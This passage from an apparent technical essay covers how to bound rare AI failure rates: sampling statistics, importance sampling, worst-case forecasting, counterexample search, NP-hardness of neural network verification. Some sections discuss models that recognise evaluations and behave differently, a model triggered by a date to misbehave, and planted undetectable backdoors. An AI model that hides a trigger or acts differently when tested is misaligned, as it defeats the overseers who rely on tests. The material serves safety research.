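Bringing this down to 5% takes ln(19(1 − π)/π)/ε tests. With π at 50% that is 2.9/ε, almost the same as the ordinary count. With π at 90% it falls to 0.75/ε, or 7,500 tests for a limit of 10⁻⁴. This fourfold reduction is useful, but ordinary testing still cannot verify a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. With π at 95% no tests are needed, because the starting assumption already meets the 5% target.

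The value of π, the probability of perfection, therefore needs its own justification. A proof is a natural source, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence about the absence of bugs supports a claim about π more directly than a claim about any particular failure rate. A π of 90% seems modest for an ACAS Xu network with a proof of property 3, since the remaining doubt concerns the trusted base. If a coding agent has already deleted people's files, its π is zero and the method does not reduce the number of tests needed.

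### When the assumptions are wrong

All these counts assume independent tests. Suppose an engineer makes 30,000 prompts for an agent by rewording each of 300 tasks a hundred times. If all the versions of a task always pass or fail together, there are only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. With real rewordings, the effective number of tests is between 300 and 30,000. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite measurements in which small format changes switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Rewordings therefore add information, and a test set that uses a single format leaves out variation that users will introduce.

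The test inputs must also come from the operating distribution. If the probabilities that the test and operating distributions assign to any set of inputs differ by at most d, the failure rate in use can be as high as ε + d. With d at 1%, a tested limit of 0.01% becomes 1.01%, and more tests from the wrong distribution hardly lower it. Engineers sometimes deliberately oversample dangerous situations and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling, which the next section covers.

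A fair comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers has to account for where each drives. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are usually milder, so the roads may account for part of the difference in severity.

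The number of tests needed also depends on how many violations the judge catches. Suppose an engineer tests the agent that must not delete files without permission, and the judge catches 80% of violations. If the true violation rate is p, the rate of reported violations is 0.8p. So n tests with no reported violations limit p to 3/(0.8n), and the engineer needs 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. That is a small increase if the 80% is right. The engineer can measure the catch rate by planting known violations, but even a judge that catches all 50 of 50 is only shown to catch at least 94%, at 95% confidence.

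The planted violations also have to resemble the real ones. If all 50 are ordinary file commands, a judge that checks only file commands will catch them all and still miss a deletion made through a cloud provider, like the one at PocketOS. The engineer can't use clean runs, however many, to put a limit on the rate of violations that the judge never detects. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand will also produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 runs, and a person has to read each one. If nobody does, the engineer cannot claim a failure rate much below one in a thousand.

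Finally, the system has to behave in tests as it does in use. An ACAS Xu network meets this condition automatically, because the same five numbers always give the same five scores. A language model can detect clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or an empty disk, and act differently. This is another mismatch between distributions, since the test inputs contain clues that real inputs lack. If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of them, only 3,000 of 30,000 tests provide evidence about its failure rate in use, and none do if it recognises them all.

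OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Neither finding includes a recognition rate that an engineer could put into the formula. Making tests harder to tell from real use, for example by replaying real sessions in a copy of the user's computer, addresses the problem more directly than adding tests does.

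### Certificates for regulators

Failure-rate claims are useful to regulators because a tester can check them without seeing inside the system. Levy and Perl observe that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require evidence of safety but do not state an acceptable failure probability. They propose that a public authority set that probability and the range of input variations to cover. A developer or an outside body would then test the system against both, and repeat the test after every material update.

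Their tool for the second step, RoMA, makes small random changes to one input and records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer for each changed version. It fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

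Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which the formulas above suggest is far too ambitious to verify by testing. With Hoeffding's inequality, an error margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or about 73,000 years at a million images a second. If no input fails, 4.6 billion are enough for the same limit and confidence. These counts treat the hourly limit as a limit per image, but a camera that takes ten images a second would need a limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

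Fitting a normal curve to the scores can reduce the number of samples needed, since the curve extends to events that nobody has observed. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples contain almost nothing beyond four, so checking that the scores look normal cannot confirm that the curve is accurate that far from the mean. Levy and Perl report one comparison in which RoMA's estimate for a language model with typing errors in its input was 94.44%, against an exact value of 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the difference is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. The scores also failed the test for normality, so the formal guarantee did not apply.

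A limit of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand would be realistic for such a certificate. The same restriction already applies under older standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

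### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input near a chosen one, including inputs that an attacker picks, if the engineer changes the system. In randomised smoothing, which *Science of Safe AI* lists among the certification methods for robust training, the engineer replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture x, g makes many copies of x, adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

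Moving x a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. The share of copies that get each answer therefore cannot change abruptly, however erratic f is. If the most common answer has probability at least p_A, which must be above one half, g gives the same answer for every picture within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

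Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the engineer estimates a lower limit from samples with the Clopper–Pearson bound. A typical choice is 100,000 noisy copies per picture at 99.9% confidence. If f gives the same answer on all of them, p_A is at least 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. A hundred times as many samples would raise R only to 4.83σ, so certifying large radii by sampling alone takes a very large number of samples. Certifying 1,000 pictures at the typical setting takes 100 million runs, whatever the size of the network. The certificate applies to g, not f, so the deployed system must also run f on many noisy copies of each picture, which slows every answer. More noise gives a larger radius, but f makes more mistakes on noisier pictures.

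The radius also covers only a small change to each number when the input has many dimensions. A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If an attacker may change each of them by up to t, the total distance can reach 388t, because 388 is the square root of 150,528. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ at 0.25, the radius of 0.95 covers a change of only 0.0025 to every number, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers often test classifiers against changes of eight steps. Covering those would take a σ of about 3.2, and no classifier could recognise a picture under noise more than three times as large as the range from black to white. Other noise distributions do not remove this dependence on the number of pixels.

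## Finding or estimating violations too rare for ordinary tests

Ruling out a failure rate above ε takes about 3/ε runs without a violation when test inputs are drawn from the operating distribution. If that many runs are impractical, engineers can sample more often where violations are more common and correct the estimate for that bias, extrapolate from the worst cases they have measured, or search directly for a counterexample. Each method reduces the number of runs needed only under assumptions that plain sampling does not require.

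### Importance sampling

In the earlier example, one random encounter in a thousand met the conditions of ACAS Xu's property 3, so an engineer needed 30 million encounters to collect 30,000 relevant ones. If the engineer can generate relevant encounters directly, 30,000 runs are enough. If none of them fails, the failure rate among relevant encounters is below one in ten thousand at 95% confidence, and the rate over all encounters is below one in ten million, because only a thousandth of them are relevant. This is the simplest form of importance sampling. The engineer has to know what fraction of encounters are relevant, and if that figure is wrong, the bound on the overall rate is wrong by the same factor.

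In general, let p(x) be the probability of x in the operating distribution and q(x) its probability in the distribution that the engineer samples from. Let h(x) be 1 if x violates the invariant and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the failure rate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of x. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true rate on average. Each x turns up with probability q(x) and then counts for p(x)/q(x), so q cancels:

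Σ q(x) h(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ h(x) p(x) = P, the failure rate, summed over all x

This works for any q that gives nonzero probability to every violation possible under p. The estimate leaves out any violation that q can never produce.

Single estimates can still be far from the average. Their variance is

(1/k) [Σ h(x) p(x)²/q(x) − P²]

The sum becomes huge if q gives some violation a much lower probability than p does. The ideal q would produce only violations, in proportion to their probabilities under p. Every weight would then equal P, so one sample would give P exactly, but constructing this q requires already knowing P.

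Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy does so half the time, with the same relative frequencies among the different harmful answers. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002, and 500 samples from the copy estimate the original model's rate to within about 9% at 95% confidence. Plain sampling would need about 5 million samples for the same precision.

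Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of harmful answer, and the altered copy gives the second kind only once in a million tries. A set of 500 samples will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. About one set in 2,000 will contain one such answer, with a weight of 50, and the estimate will jump to 0.1, a thousand times too high. The average over many sets is still right. But an engineer who draws one set will most likely see nothing unusual in it and calculate a small margin of error around an estimate that is about half the true rate.

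Long outputs make the weights harder to control. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 10% in either direction, the weights of 1,000-token answers typically vary by a factor of about 24.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without special wording to get around safeguards. For each request, they first collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of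 at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer when none did. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because even if every Olmo answer it flagged were harmless, its false-alarm rate would be only about two in 100,000. At that rate, about 18% of requests to any model would have at least one false alarm, so most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models is probably real. This assumes that the judge errs equally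 often on all five models.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request requires 3.1 million answers for each model. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each model so that it gave harmful answers more often. They could also blend in some of the original model's behaviour to keep the sample weights moderate, and they used a tenth of the requests to choose the best version of the copy. The weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the unaltered model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough.

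The plain estimates are also rough at such low rates. If the true rate is 10⁻⁴, a set of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request whose set contained no harmful answers, so their lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, have no independent check. A kind of harmful answer that the method missed would be hardest to notice in these cases.

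The failure rate for one request is also a poor predictor of the rate for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. A tester who wants a failure rate for the operating distribution must therefore sample many requests as well as many answers.

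The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues give a version of the formula for longer exchanges but did not test it. For the agent that must not delete files, the computer's responses would cancel out of the weight, because the computer responds to a given command in the same way whichever model issued it. But the model can produce many thousands of tokens in an hour's session, and the calculation would have to multiply the ratios for all of them.

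### Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output

Importance sampling can also be applied to the inputs, using a search to find the ones worth sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They defined eight simple input distributions, such as random strings of Python code, and chose 256 target tokens for each. A "violation" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was the target. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) per distribution to measure the true rates, and kept only targets with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these targets even once.

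One method calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and samples the helpful tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the score. The random walk can account for combinations of tokens, and it did better than the first method on the larger models. Both outperformed methods that fit a curve to the model's internal values, and those outperformed plain sampling.

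These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate with a formula fitted to targets whose true rates they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that someone testing a real system would not have those rates. On the same benchmark, they found that the search methods' estimates were frequently zero for the rarest targets.

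Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting instead. It starts with random points, keeps the ones closest to a violation, makes varied copies of them that are at least as close, and repeats. If a tenth of the points survive each round, nine rounds reach an event with probability 10⁻⁹, and each round involves estimating a probability of only one in ten. Text cannot be varied smoothly, so they vary the values in the model's final layer. This adds the assumption that a fitted distribution describes those values well. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was the most accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. An engineer who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method, but one with a limited budget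 for investigating alarms might not.

Wu and Hilton give an example where finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. The hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

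In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton described a less artificial case, a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester would have to write documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in invented news. Hilton suggests randomising details the tester cannot guess, such as the president's name, so that at least some documents are convincing. The tester would then have to estimate a very small probability without finding a convincing document, probably by using the network's internals, which a later section discusses.

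### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

A developer who has tested only 1,000 requests may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each request's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that has produced only harmless answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The highest probabilities in a small test set show how quickly the maximum rises as the set gets larger.

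The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the Gumbel shape implies that, far enough into the tail,

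ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. The forecast −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst request has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in a set of 100 and 10⁻⁴ in a set of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 0.2%) for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 0.3%, nearly six times lower. Small errors in the test set affect the forecast more the further it extrapolates, and ten points do little to average them out.

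Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 requests. The forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more requests than the test set. Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

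The average error for the worst request was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So most forecasts are useful but some are badly wrong, and the developer cannot tell in advance which. Larger test sets helped, with 86% of the misuse forecasts falling within a factor of ten when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000.

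Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per request. A real answer can be harmful in many different wordings, so measuring its probability takes repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that did this, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they included only substances for which no request in a set of 100 had reached a 50% probability of a harmful answer. The method reduces the number of requests to test, but each request may need many runs. With an agent whose sessions last an hour, 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would take more than 11 years of machine time. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs per request, and Angell and colleagues used their estimates from it as inputs to a similar forecast.

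Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same distribution, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and they tested only three. The method also assumes that the worst failures are extreme versions of milder ones. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase may give no sign of this on any other request, in which case its ten highest scores would provide no information about the phrase.

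### Searching for a counterexample

An engineer who only wants to know whether the invariant can fail can search for one violating input instead of estimating a probability. This search is called falsification, and it can use any method. For networks with known weights, the usual method is a gradient attack. It starts from a random permitted input, calculates which small change to each number in the input would bring the output closest to a violation, applies those changes, and moves the input back into the permitted range if it has left. After many such steps, it starts again from a different input. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of a benchmark of image networks for the 2025 verification contest ran attacks of 100 steps from 1,000 starting points while preparing it, and removed the images on which the attack succeeded.

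A common approach for language models is automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts that might make another misbehave. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can help divide a budget between prompt-writing models. The team compared a cheap model with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and forecast which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

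A successful search proves that the system can violate the invariant, but not how often it would do so in use. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find cases too rare to matter. Neither a failed search nor a set of hand-picked test encounters supports a bound on the failure rate. The search may have got stuck at a point where every small change worsened its score, or started too far from the violating region.

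SobolBox's results in the 2025 contest show how unreliable a failed search can be. The tool reports "unsat" whenever its search finds no violation, whereas its competitors mostly do so only after a proof. The last two columns of the table give the results before and after the contest rescored them with a small tolerance.

| Tool | Regular benchmarks entered | Violations found | Wrong or unsupported answers, exact check | Wrong or unsupported answers, with tolerance |
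|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 14 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 11 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 15 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox entered only nine of the 16 regular benchmarks by the contest's count (its own entry lists eight, plus one from the extended track), so its 317 violations are not directly comparable with α,β-CROWN's 1,082. If its 55 wrong answers under the exact check were all "unsat", like the 382 that the tolerance added, then 95% of its "unsat" answers held up under the exact check and only 63% with the tolerance. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so answering "unsat" after a search finds no violation raises the expected score only if the answer is right at least 94% of the time.

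Sampling the input space evenly also becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, 10,000 points amount to a grid with about six values per input. For the safeNLP networks, which have 30 inputs, they amount to fewer than two values per input, so the search for violations has to rely almost entirely on optimisation.

The contest can mark an "unsat" answer as wrong only if some tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the right answer in advance. Otherwise, the missed violation goes uncounted. To address this, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark called SoundnessBench. Every problem in it has a counterexample, so an "unsat" answer probably reveals a bug. Some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard for gradient attacks to find. SobolBox did not enter that benchmark.

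### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Someone who trains a network can hide a violation from ordinary tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor. With a secret key, it can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the network approves it. The bank tests the network on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong. The failure rate it measures is correct, since almost no ordinary application contains the secret change. But customers can buy the change from the company and have their applications approved.

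Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the tester may see and in what the proof assumes.

The first works for any classifier, against a tester who can only run the classifier on chosen inputs. The company adds a part that treats each input as a message followed by a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the added part determines the output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

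Reading the weights does not help a tester find such an input either, though it might reveal that the network contains a signature checker, which this construction does not try to hide. Seeing past inputs that triggered the backdoor does not help anyone make new ones. The company can also build the network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

The second result holds even when the tester can see everything, including all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main construction, the hidden units compute cosines, and their weights are chosen at random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, except that it draws these weights from a distribution that only looks random. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained network if certain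 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. This type of backdoor is easier to copy, because the same secret change works on every input and a single example reveals it.

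The second result also limits formal proof. If an efficient, sound verifier could prove for most honestly trained networks of this kind that no small change to an input alters the answer, it could be used to detect backdoors, because it could never prove this for a backdoored network, where the property is false. The hardness assumption rules out such a detector. An efficient verifier must therefore fail on almost all the honest networks too, at least for changes as large as the backdoor uses. A slow verifier could still succeed. "Efficient" describes how running time grows with network size, so the result does not conflict with the proofs for small networks like those of ACAS Xu.

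The result assumes a trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose, so it does not imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. The version that withstands full inspection has been proven only for these simple networks. A buyer who does not trust the trainer could insist on supplying the random numbers and on seeing a proof that the trainer followed the procedure, but this works only if the buyer knows which procedure to ask for.

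Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the buyer can defend against the backdoor without finding it by using randomised smoothing, which adds noise to inputs and removes the effect of any change much smaller than that noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and enough noise to cover those might make the network useless on ordinary inputs.

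## How hard exact checking is in the worst case

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has fairly precise results on how hard it can be to settle the question exactly.

The problem is to decide whether any permitted input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output, where linear inequalities define both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the problem's length. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other NP problem, because each of them can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time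 method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the 2017 proof and repaired them. They did not doubt the result, and their proof is more informative than the original.

### The certificate for a violation

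Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, since running the network on it once confirms the violation. But they gave no limit on how many digits the input's real numbers might need, so the certificate might not be short.

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Let z be a unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and y its output. Once the list is known, each unit reduces to linear conditions:

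on: z ≥ 0 and y = z

off: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

Together with the inequalities on inputs and outputs, these conditions form a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Any solution includes a violating input. Conversely, if a violating input exists, the on/off pattern it produces is a valid certificate. For an ACAS Xu network, the certificate is 300 bits long.

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If a network has only 20, a verifier can try all 1,048,576 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs and solve one linear program for each. For any fixed number of ReLUs, the time is polynomial in the size of the rest of the problem.

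### A formula written as a network

The other half of the proof shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause hold. Here is a small example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

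To turn it into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. Each clause gets one ReLU, which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

h₂ = max(0, a − b + c − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a + b − c − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃, which equals 1 when all three clauses hold. Setting a and c to 1 and b to 0 makes the second clause false, so h₂ is 1 and y₁ is 0. Setting all three variables to 1 satisfies the formula, so y₁ is 1.

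The network also accepts fractions, however. If every input is ½, then every clause unit outputs 0 and y₁ is 1, whatever the formula. A second output has to rule out such inputs:

y₂ = 3/2 − Σ [max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½)], summed over x = a, b, c

The bracketed term is the distance between x and ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1, so y₂ is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. When every input is ½, y₂ is 1.5.

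We call an output forbidden when y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The translation takes little more time than reading the formula, so a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

The network has nine hidden units, one per clause and two per variable. The SAT ReLU benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues include in the 2025 verification contest has the same layout and the same two output conditions. Edoardo Manino built it from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with up to 100 variables. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers.

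The error in this half of the 2017 proof was in the part that rejects fractions. Katz and colleagues used a test with a small tolerance, and Sälzer and Lange show that every number between 0 and 1 passes it. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with the test based on distance from ½, and Katz and colleagues published a different repair in 2021. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It remains NP-hard for networks with eight layers whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive), so coarse rounding of the weights does not make exact checking easy in general.

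### Why a proof of safety may be long

An engineer usually hopes that no permitted input violates the invariant. Sälzer and Lange note that deciding whether this is true is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. A short certificate can therefore demonstrate any violation, but nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every safe network.

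If the linear program for one pattern of on and off units has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Multiplying the program's conditions by suitable numbers and adding them gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1, and checking the multipliers is quick. A proof for the whole network can be long because it must rule out every pattern, and there are many. Verifiers that use branch and bound can eliminate huge groups of patterns together, and their proofs are often manageable. But if every safe network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

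### Other questions, other difficulties

Changing the network or the question can make the problem easier or harder.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network reach a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| The same, with a fixed number of ReLUs | polynomial |
| The same, with a fixed number of inputs and layers | polynomial, but the power grows with both |
| The same, with one input and any number of layers | NP-complete |
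| Is a ReLU network safe on all permitted inputs? | coNP-complete |
| What is its largest output, to within a constant factor? | NP-hard |
| How many 0/1 inputs violate the invariant? | #P-complete |
| Does a network trained to solve 3-SAT accept only satisfiable formulas? | one level above NP and coNP |
| Can a sigmoid or tanh network reach a forbidden output? | possibly beyond any algorithm |

The number of inputs limits how many regions an exact check may have to cover. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between on and off along a flat boundary in the input space. With n units and d inputs, these boundaries divide the space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, and the network is linear on each. A network with 50 units and five inputs has at most 2.4 million regions, few enough to solve a linear program for each. The safeNLP networks also have one hidden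 layer, but their 128 units and 30 inputs allow about 2 × 10²⁹ regions. Extra layers can divide each region again. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, so its limit is about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, far fewer than the number of on/off patterns but still too many to list.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, including the output layer, with at most n units in each, its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the problem. A better algorithm might confine d to a separate factor, as in 2^d × n³. With 1,000 units and five inputs, that would take 32 billion steps, compared with 10¹⁵ for n^d. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

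Froese and colleagues show that verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour in a graph with k colours, so that all k chosen nodes are linked to one another. They build a network with k inputs, in which the value of each input picks a node of one colour. The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a set of nodes exists and at least 1 lower if none does. The colour problem is W[1]-hard, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which few theorists expect.

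Froese and colleagues prove that exact checking is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the networks can be arbitrarily deep. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, so k such layers give 2ᵏ linear pieces. This lets one number encode a separate true/false choice in each of its binary digits.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, shows that networks with one hidden layer and "two-level lattice" networks can be verified in time polynomial in the number of units, if the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the constraints are fixed. The time is still exponential in the number of inputs. A lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and returns the maximum of those minimums. It can change from one linear function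 to another only where the two are equal, so the possible boundaries can be read directly from its weights.

The largest lattice networks in the 2025 contest have two inputs and 64 linear functions, which give 2,016 possible boundaries and at most about 2 million regions. Written in the standard format, however, these networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. A deep network can have exponentially many different linear pieces, in which case a lattice version of it would need exponentially many units.

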